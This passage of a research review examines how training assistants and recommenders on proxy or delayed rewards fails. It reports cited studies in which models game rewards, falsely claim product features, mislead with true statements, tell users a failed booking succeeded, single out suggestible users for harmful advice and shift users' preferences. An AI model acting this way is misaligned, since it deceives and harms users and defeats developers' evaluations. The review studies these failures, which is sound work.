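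Some of the shortfall is due to chance. If a surrogate equals the true value plus random error, the highest-scoring answers tend to be ones whose errors raised their scores. When true values and errors both follow bell curves and vary equally, only half of any apparent gain is real. This effect alone would shrink the gains from training but not reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

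According to results summarised in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether heavy optimisation does harm depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extremely good answers. If extremely good answers are more common, optimising keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the benefit fades to nothing and can then turn into harm. Shopping advice looks risky by this standard because a sufficiently misleading answer could sell almost anything, while even perfect advice can only match people with products that suit them.

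*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and that correcting for length did not solve the problem.

More data and larger reward models reduced overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models also helps. These measures would not necessarily stop assistant C. The experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels can also differ from what people want, which their set-up doesn't capture. The invented shop's records correctly show that 95 of C's customers kept their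 purchases, so ten reward models trained on those records would all give C a high score.

Gao and colleagues also thought their GPT-3-generation models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

### Where long-term proxies have worked

Spotify has trained a recommender on a prediction of long-term listening, and it worked well. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how the company suggests podcasts that a listener has never tried. The older system picked the show that the listener was most likely to play. The new one multiplies that chance by a forecast of what follows:

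score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected days of listening over the next 59 days)

Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would then come back on two more days. The same listener has only a 6% chance of trying a daily news show, but would come back on nine more days. Counting the first day, the interview show scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 and the news show scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.60, so Spotify would now suggest the news show.

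In the first test, Spotify gave each user one recommendation and followed them for 60 days. The two systems recommended different shows for 63% of users. Among these users, the new system led to fewer first listens, but it increased time spent on the recommended show by 81% and the number of days on which people played it by 32%. A second test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. In the eighth week, total podcast listening was up by 1.7%, so the recommended shows had not simply replaced others.

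Spotify had estimated how often people return to a show using data on everyone who discovered it in the app, including through search. The forecast relied on the surrogacy assumption that people who found the show through a recommendation would return just as often. The first test checked this directly, and the predictions matched the results almost perfectly.

Spotify's recommender had few ways to game its reward. It chose from existing podcasts, which editors had picked by hand in the first test, and it could not rewrite a show or make it harder to stop listening. A language model writes its own answers, so it has far more ways to raise its score. Spotify's success was also measured by how much people listened. Maystre and colleagues treat a lasting habit as a sign of satisfaction, but people can also form habits they would rather not have, as in the earlier model of moreish content.

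Pinterest trained a recommender to encourage people to return to content they had already seen. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that in a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited content rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. This is weaker evidence than Spotify's rise in total listening, because the clicks closely match what the system was trained to increase.

*The Boston Globe* used a surrogate index to decide which subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018, Yang and colleagues cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They predicted each subscriber's three-year revenue from six months of payments and reading, then used the predictions to learn a rule for who should get the offer. The rule selected 21% of subscribers.

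In a comparison after 18 months, a rule learned from predicted revenue earned $8 less per subscriber than one learned from actual revenue (95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more). The two rules agreed on 72% of subscribers. An index built on one month of data did no better than giving nobody a discount. The discount lasted eight weeks, so the index could not reflect what subscribers did when the price went back up.

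Yang and colleagues estimate a benefit of $4–5 million over three years across this experiment and a larger one in 2019. That estimate comes from the surrogate index, not from three years of actual revenue.

Their theory requires only that the index ranks the possible actions correctly for each kind of customer. The first experiment had just two actions, a discount or none, and the second had seven. A language model can write countless answers, and the index would have to rank all of them correctly. The invented shop's index puts A and B in the right order but wrongly ranks C above both.

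### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta's chatbot provides the clearest case of a surrogate that predicted well and then changed under training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to train the chatbot on ordinary users' reactions. They chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, partly because people who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active again in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up.

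Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, and at first used it only for evaluation. Across ten versions of the chatbot that were not trained to get hearts, they found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's average score for each version and the change in hearts when real users tried it. They concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to avoid releasing bad versions.

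They then added the score to the training reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each resulting version on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward model correctly predicted that hearts would increase. But people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained versions therefore learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye on every turn even though the user kept writing.

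For every million replies, that version produced about 21,000 extra goodbyes and 280 extra hearts. Even if each extra goodbye doubled a reply's usual one-in-1,000 chance of a heart, the goodbyes would account for only about 21 of the extra hearts. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also noticed. Some users may well have liked that tone, but the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so a cheerful reply could earn hearts without being accurate.

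Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were linked to retention, but they don't report whether the trained versions kept more users. After training, a heart may reflect a well-timed goodbye rather than a conversation the user enjoyed, which would make it a weaker predictor of whether the user will return. Han and colleagues suspect that the goodbyes could please people in the short term but reduce long-term engagement, and they list retention among the signals to explore next.

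The paper's introduction says that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop. That description better fits the version with less weight on hearts, which lost 4% and showed no repeated goodbyes. Ordinary pre-launch checks can miss a change like this. OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

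### Limiting drift

The simplest defence is to stop training before the true score falls, as AdLlama's developers tried to do. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising drift had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not improve the true score for a given amount of drift, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The safe amount of drift depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as follows:

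gain ∝ √(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons in the data and *K* is the permitted drift. Allowing drift well beyond log *M* brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In its simplest form, it implies that this 500-fold increase in data would justify about twice as much drift and yield about 40% more gain. Like those of Gao and colleagues, the experiments used a large reward model in place of people. They also involved selecting among answers that a model had already written instead of training a new model.

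Drift limits stop gibberish better than they stop assistant C. Suppose the starting assistant recommends a hard-to-return item in 10% of its answers. Raising that to 50%, with no other change, produces only 0.51 units of drift, less than the 0.64 produced by picking the best of four answers. C's answers would look like normal shopping advice, and a limit loose enough to allow useful learning would probably allow C as well.

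Developers can also reduce the weight on the risky reward, as Meta did. Han and colleagues found that comparing the results of several weights was an effective way to limit the damage. They also suggest counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, so that a pointless goodbye would earn no reward. This works only if answers that use the trick score poorly on helpfulness.

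### Refitting on fresh outcomes

A developer can also retrain the reward model on how people respond to the latest version. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total drift into *k* equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, should increase the gain from reinforcement learning by β*d* log *k*. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4β*d*, and doubling that addition would take 16 rounds. Retraining doesn't remove the part of the shortfall that comes from chance.

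*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated refitting and found a similar pattern. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but so did the gains. Models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if that round had overoptimised. Starting each round again from the original model was safer but limited how far the model could improve.

Refitting is easiest when outcomes arrive quickly. Taobao's search-suggestion system can update every day because its reward uses clicks, and *AIGQ* reports that these updates keep the training data close to what users currently see. The invented shop, by contrast, would need a year to count repeat orders from C's customers.

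Even then, refitting might not help. Suppose the shop waits a year and refits its index on equal numbers of A's and C's shoppers. Many of C's customers who kept their purchases never came back, so a kept purchase now predicts 1.81 repeat orders instead of 2.1. But that is still more than no purchase predicts, and C still has more kept purchases than A.

| Index | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.65 |
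| Refitted with the same measures | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Refitted, with a measure of whether the item is hard to return | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Actual repeat orders | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Fresh data lower both predictions but still leave the wrong assistant ahead. The shop ranks the assistants correctly only when it adds a measure that separates C's kept purchases from A's, which requires someone to work out what C is doing. With further training, the assistant could then learn another way to prevent returns that the new measure misses, such as telling customers to wait until the return window has closed.

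### Keeping some users on the old model

A long-run holdout would reveal the drop in repeat orders however assistant C had raised its score, so nobody would need to guess the method. If the holdout group kept assistant A, the shop would eventually see 0.62 repeat orders per shopper in that group and 0.60 among C's customers. Sigerson and colleagues likewise conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

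The difference is small, so the holdout has to be large. If the number of repeat orders typically varies by about 1.5 between shoppers, the shop would need roughly 88,000 shoppers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large platform could manage that, but it would still have to wait a year while C advised everyone outside the holdout. It could limit the harm by giving C to only a small share of customers at first.

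A holdout also can't replace the surrogate during training, because it measures the effect of a whole version of the assistant, not of a single answer. Spotify's data show how hard it would be to reward individual recommendations by their effect on everything a user does. Maystre and colleagues compared the old and new systems by total podcast listening over the 60 days after one recommendation. Even with 2.56 million users, they could not detect a difference. They estimated that this approach would need more than 120,000 times as much data as their own.

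Frequent retraining makes a holdout harder to interpret. If the shop updates its assistant every month, a year-long holdout compares the old assistant with twelve successive versions. The result may show that the updates together did harm without showing which one caused it. Sigerson and colleagues list such evolving treatments as an unsolved problem.

The slowness of a holdout offers some protection against gaming. A training run can test a surrogate millions of times, but a company that gets one holdout result a year has little chance to learn how to game the holdout.

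## Can a model be trained on ratings given after the outcome is known?

Training requires a score for each answer, which a long-run holdout can't provide. One way to get these scores is hindsight feedback, in which raters judge an answer after seeing how the decision turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on simulated hindsight feedback. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a simulator to play out the purchase and show the rater the result before the rater judges the assistant.

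### Why a rating at the end of a chat can mislead

A shopper's rating at the end of a chat depends on how they expect the purchase to go, and they base much of that expectation on what the assistant has just told them. Training on these ratings therefore rewards the assistant both for giving better advice and for making the shopper more optimistic.

Liang and colleagues express the difference with two quantities. Let *s* be the facts about the products, *z* the shopper's state of mind after the chat, and *u*(*s*, *z*) how well off the shopper ends up on average if the facts are *s* and they act on *z*. In simplified notation:

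foresight value = Σ *b*(*s* | *z*) × *u*(*s*, *z*)

hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *z*)

Both sums run over everything that might be true of the products. In the foresight value, *b*(*s* | *z*) is the probability the shopper assigns to each possibility after the chat. In the hindsight value, *P*(*s*) is the probability a simulator assigns to each possibility without access to the chat. The shopper's state of mind affects the hindsight value only through what they decide to buy.

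Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television. An 8K set is worth 1 to them and any other set −1. The assistant convinces them that a certain set is 95% likely to be 8K, so its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The simulator's estimate is 20%, so the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. If the assistant exaggerates more and the shopper becomes 99% sure, the foresight value rises to 0.98, but the hindsight value stays at −0.60. The assistant can raise the hindsight value only by getting the shopper to buy a different television or none.

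### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. Each shopper needs a particular feature and can buy one of three options or nothing. Every option has a price and eight other features. The assistant sees these in a table with some entries unspecified. The shopper has to ask about them, though in some versions the shopper can see the prices.

True utility, the measure of how well the shopper did, has three cases:

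- It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing.
- It is −1 if the product lacks the feature the shopper needs.
- Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the shopper paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, simulated the shopper. It visited two shops and judged which had served it better. It did this straight after the chats for ordinary training, and for hindsight training only after it had made its choice and learned whether the product had the feature it needed. The researchers trained each assistant, a smaller Llama model, on 10,000 of these comparisons. No person gave feedback in either case, so "ordinary" training here means RLHF with a simulated human.

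They trained the assistants with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and with DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons. The table shows the results for Llama 2, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | When the simulated shopper gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Right after the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
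| PPO | Right after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

During ordinary training, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average true utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of shoppers bought something without the feature they needed. A company that tracked only satisfaction would have chosen the assistant with the lowest true utility in the table.

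Hindsight training produced a positive average of 0.18, only a little better than buying nothing. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because in some cases no option had the required feature. The same pattern appeared when the assistants recommended restaurants and online courses.

In one printed example of what went wrong, a shopper wanted the cheapest 8K television. The assistant trained on immediate feedback correctly said that two of the three sets had 8K, then recommended the third, at $1,010, and claimed that it had 8K too, although the table didn't specify its resolution. The hindsight-trained assistant recommended the cheaper of the two sets that did have 8K, at $1,438.

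The training also affected Llama 3 outside shopping conversations. Liang and colleagues trained it only on those conversations, then gave it general tests of truthfulness.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM: accuracy on tests of made-up information | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval: spotting made-up answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
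| HaluEval: spotting made-up claims in summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM: changing answers to suit the user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

The hindsight-trained model also did better than the ordinarily trained one on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. Some of its gains over the starting model are small, and the paper's table gives no margins of error. But hindsight training at least did not make the model less truthful elsewhere, whereas ordinary training mostly did.

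### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3, one trained each way, on 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with one of the assistants. They chose from a short list of questions, received replies generated in advance, decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose to keep or return the product. The regret rate in this study is the share who chose to return it.

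| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two assistants about the same, and the gap of 0.05 points could easily be chance. Once they knew the outcome, they rated the ordinary assistant more than a point lower, while their ratings of the other barely changed. On average, people who used the ordinary assistant would have been better off buying nothing.

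Immediate ratings were also more informative when the assistant was honest. They correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained assistant, but not for the ordinary one. A company might therefore find that immediate ratings track welfare well at first but poorly once it trains on them, as happened with the hearts Meta used as a reward.

The reported p-values are tiny, but they were calculated as if the 200 participants were independent. The replies were generated in advance, so participants were reacting to text from only ten scenarios per model. The hindsight-trained assistant did consistently better across the scenarios, which is reassuring. The study did not include the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the gap arose because ordinary training did harm and how much because hindsight training helped.

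### What the model says and what it believes

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group compared Llama 3 before and after ordinary training. They varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the shopper wanted.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
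|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These increases are far larger than those El and Zou found, which were at most one extra misleading pitch per hundred. The simulated shop probably explains much of the difference. Each shopper wanted one particular feature, so a false "yes" was an easy way to please them, and the rater never found out it was false.

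The researchers also estimated what the model believed by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave each answer. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised it by about 0.29. The main change was that the model stopped reporting what it believed, not that it became confused about the products, so a more accurate product table would probably not have helped much.

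Training also made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more common and more harmful. A reply might, for example, praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A paltering reply lowered the shopper's true utility by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 after. Checking each sentence for accuracy would miss paltering, but a buyer who learned the outcome could still report a bad purchase.

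*Machine Bullshit* supports the claim that training on immediate ratings makes models more misleading, but it does not test models trained on hindsight ratings. It also reuses the models from the earlier study, so it isn't an independent replication. On a new set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four kinds of misleading language it measured rose by only about 8 to 10% after training on immediate ratings. Another language model labelled the replies, and people often disagreed about which ones were misleading.

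### What the buyer never learns

Hindsight feedback can only correct mistakes that the outcome reveals. In a failure case reported by Liang and colleagues, a shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant says that only the $950 model qualifies, and the shopper buys it. The racks adjust, so the shopper is satisfied and never learns that they overpaid by $180.

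This is called partial hindsight, because the rater learns only about the product they bought. Training with oracle hindsight, which reveals everything, aligned satisfaction with true utility. Real buyers usually get only partial hindsight. A person the assistant wrongly talked out of buying gets even less, as the non-buyers in the human study did.

Regret was also unusually simple in this shop, because the researchers told each participant what to look for and nobody had to decide whether they really wanted a new television. An assistant that talks people into buying things they don't need would score well as long as the product had the stated feature. Returning a product cost participants nothing, not even postage, so the study's return rate should be a cleaner measure of regret than a real shop's. Participants also had no money at stake, and half finished in under five minutes.

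### When quality takes months to show

A buyer can check a television's resolution on the first day, but a mattress may take a year to sag. Liang and colleagues calculated how much a rater could miss by judging too early. If each period matters γ times as much as the one before, and the rater has seen *N* periods after the purchase, the share of the possible benefit or harm still to come is at most:

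unseen share = γ^(*N* + 1)

Suppose that each week with a mattress matters 2% less than the week before, so γ is 0.98. Up to 90% of what matters could still lie ahead after four weeks, and up to 34% after a year. Hindsight feedback given after a month is therefore still largely a forecast, which the assistant's claims can influence.

A simulator removes the need to wait for the outcome, but only by predicting how the mattress will hold up. In the experiment, the product table contained the answer. No table lists how much a mattress will sag over the next year, so a shop would have to predict that from past customers' records. The simulator would then be a kind of surrogate index with no early data about the new purchase, and would have the same problems of confounding and change over time.

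### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator doesn't reward the assistant for lying, because the assistant's words can't change what the simulator predicts. They tested a weaker simulator by using Llama 2, the model they were training, to simulate the outcomes. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, lower than the 0.18 from the stronger simulator but still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

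But an assistant can exploit a simulator's mistakes without lying. Suppose that 90% of people who buy a sturdy blender are satisfied, and the simulator predicts this correctly. Only 70% of people who buy a cheap blender are satisfied, but the simulator predicts 95%. If satisfaction counts as 1 and dissatisfaction as −1, the simulator gives the sturdy blender an average score of 0.80 and the cheap one 0.90, though the cheap one's true average is 0.40. Hindsight training would then teach the assistant to recommend the cheap blender, which it could do while describing the blender accurately.

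The simulated shopper can also be wrong about how people react. Liang and colleagues tested theirs against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. It preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten and took the same action as people 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement with the majority were only about 75%.

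Larger comparisons give more reason for caution about simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same airline and retail tasks. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information up front and complained less. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. One of the models, GPT-5.1, also gave the conversations better overall scores than people did.

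A simulated shopper that rates every shop too generously would do little harm in hindsight training, because it only chooses between two shops. Being too lenient about one kind of problem, such as feeling rushed, would do more harm, because training would fail to discourage that problem.

Simulated users seem to work better when they are built from real behaviour. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a language model that simply played a user beat the untrained version 51% of the time, which is no clear gain. An assistant trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages beat it 58% of the time. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent's reward rose while its real competence fell, because it had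 adapted to the quirks of one simulated user. Making the simulated user more varied reduced the problem.

### Replacing the simulator with real buyers

The abstract of an earlier workshop version of *RLHS* claimed more broadly that simply delaying human feedback reduces the harm. A shop could do this without a simulator by asking its customers for ratings later. No published study appears to have trained a shopping assistant this way, but researchers have begun to collect the ratings that such training would need.

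Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer right after the conversation. It prompts them again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation, which suggests that the person may have acted on the answer. In a two-week trial, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust rating changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant, relying on ChatGPT's answer, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

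The drop in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and changes in the other ratings were not significant. Most of the conversations were about homework, and fewer than one in ten were about shopping. The repeated questions may have made people more critical, as one participant suggested. The trial shows that delayed ratings can be collected and may differ from immediate ones, but nobody has yet trained a model on these ratings.

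Evidence from outside shopping also suggests that immediate reactions can mislead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people felt slightly better when talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than when talking to one that avoided it. The effect faded over repeated conversations, with no lasting benefit to their wellbeing.

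More raters drop out when the delay is longer. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI answered a second survey about a year after the first. At that rate, a shop would have to survey about 27,000 buyers to get 10,000 ratings, and the buyers who replied might not be typical.

Real feedback would also be harder to learn from. The simulated shopper visited two shops with the same need and compared them, but a real buyer normally buys one dishwasher and sees one outcome. The shop would have to learn from single ratings by different people, which vary with luck, taste and hindsight bias, so it would need many more ratings than comparisons to learn the same thing.

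### Methods that look only part of the way ahead

Other methods avoid the wait by using evidence available sooner. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as hindsight. The model re-evaluates its answer in light of that message, and training makes the parts that now look wrong less likely. This works well for mistakes the user notices at once, such as a long reply to a yes-or-no question. But a shopper who believes a false claim may reply "Great, I'll order it", which gives the model no sign of a problem.

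Raters can also try to look ahead. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes asking them separately which advice a person would want now and which would help more in the longer term. The second question might make raters less easily swayed by appealing advice, but they are still predicting the outcome.

In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to predict the chain of events that advice could set off in society, then train on answers revised to avoid the predicted harm. The revised answers usually beat those from other methods on safety tests, but the researchers did not check these predictions against what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

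Hindsight simulation goes further than these methods because the rater sees the result of a specific purchase. Its main protection is that the simulator's input never includes what the assistant says. Real buyers hear what the assistant says and may consult it several more times before they rate it, so replacing the simulator with real people would remove some of that protection.

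## Does rewarding later outcomes tempt a model to manage its users?

When real buyers rate a purchase after a month, the assistant has had a month to influence the rating. Suppose someone orders a blender that deserves 7 out of 10. They rate products by how far they exceed expectations, and they expect a 7, so the blender scores 0. If the assistant tells them before delivery that blenders at this price tend to be noisy and flimsy, they expect a 5, and the same blender scores +2. If the assistant had instead recommended a blender that deserves an 8 and left their expectation at 7, the score would have been only +1.

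A reward for the order gives no credit for the gloomy message, because the sale is already complete. A reward for the later rating gives the message more credit than better advice would earn. The general objection to long-run rewards runs as follows:

1. Training reinforces whatever raised the score, however it did so.
2. Later ratings, returns and visits depend partly on what users want, expect and remember.
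3. An assistant can change what users want, expect and remember.
4. Some of these changes take time to pay off, so a long-run reward can reinforce influence that an immediate reward would ignore.

Discouraging complaints would work much like lowering expectations. In the earlier example, Assistant C prevented returns by recommending goods that were hard to send back. Another assistant could sell ordinary goods and then tell unhappy customers that a fault is normal or that refunds take weeks.

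An assistant could also make its users dependent on it. Suppose a customer normally places four orders a month. The assistant starts hinting that they choose badly on their own, which annoys them, and they place only two orders in the first month. After that they doubt their own judgement, consult the assistant about everything and place five orders a month. Their total is one order below the usual total after two months, equal to it after three and above it from the fourth. The effect of training therefore depends on its horizon, the period over which it credits an action with later rewards. If each message is credited with the next two months of orders, training discourages the hints, but if the horizon is six months, it encourages them.

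### What a longer horizon changes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result. They consider a system that can permanently switch a person's preferences from one set to another. Suppose the system is rewarded for the person's satisfaction at each moment, and can earn a higher average reward after the switch than it ever could without it. Then the best policy over a long enough horizon is to cause the switch.

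In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, so the system loses 100 points, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and each later exposure earns it 100. The system's total is back to zero after two steps and positive from the third, although the original Bob never wanted any of it.

A longer horizon also lets a system learn plans that need many steps. But it can discourage influence too, by revealing later harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes users trust the next recommendation less. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead doesn't. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Similarly, the pushy assistant B's sales look good until customers return their purchases.

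Rewarding later outcomes therefore helps against influence that users come to resent, but it can favour influence that they come to accept. Users could easily come to accept having their expectations or confidence lowered, since a person whose standards have changed may have no complaint.

### Recommenders that changed their simulated users

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in recommender systems, with simulated users whose preferences they can read directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated people whose tastes drift towards whatever the system makes convenient (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). People with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving everyone towards those tastes.

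The table shows total engagement over each simulated user's visits. It also shows the value of the same chosen items when judged by the tastes users started with, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
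| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement but did worse on both other measures. A company that tracked only engagement would have seen a 31% improvement. The penalty reversed the harm but reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%. The one-step recommender also shifted people's tastes, though less. The researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the experiment shows that a long horizon can cause this problem but doesn't measure how often it does.

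*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make had recommendations not affected users' later preferences. The gloomy message about the blender meets a similar test, since an assistant would not learn to send it if its messages couldn't change users' expectations.

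In one experiment, a recommender was trained to choose 30 political articles in a row, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, for simulated users who became more partisan when they saw the other side's articles. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy with centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their clicking.

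A crude alternative, which tried sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most popular, earned a similar reward without tampering. Training still repeatedly produced the tampering strategy. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will manipulate people only when the gain is large. The simulation is very simple, though, and the polarising effect is built into it.

A company can also lengthen the horizon by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, trained simulated news recommenders only to predict each user's next click. A recommender can become more accurate by learning about its users, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Training on immediate accuracy normally doesn't reward the second option, because the benefit comes later.

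The researchers then added an outer loop, which regularly replaced the worst fifth of the recommenders with copies of the best fifth. With the loop, users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained with the loop changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Repeatedly launching whichever version of an assistant retains the most customers would be a slower version of the same loop.

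Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's effort to change its users would benefit another learner. This worked in two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Singling out users who can be swayed

Short horizons don't prevent manipulation either. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations that lasted only one or two turns.

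In one task, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to avoid complaints about the failed booking by talking the user out of the trip. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another experiment, which used simulated therapy conversations, as few as 2% of users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

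Averages can hide this kind of targeting. Suppose a shopping assistant raises the regret rate from 10% to 60% among the most suggestible 2% of its customers and leaves it at 10% for everyone else. The overall regret rate rises only to 11%. To detect the targeting, the company would have to look for the affected group, and it may not know which trait the model is using to target them.

The obvious precautions worked poorly:

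- Another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead.
- Mixing in standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the data, barely reduced the harmful therapy advice. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

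Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective. Their experiment is evidence that user feedback can teach a model to manipulate, but it does not yet show that a longer horizon makes the manipulation worse.

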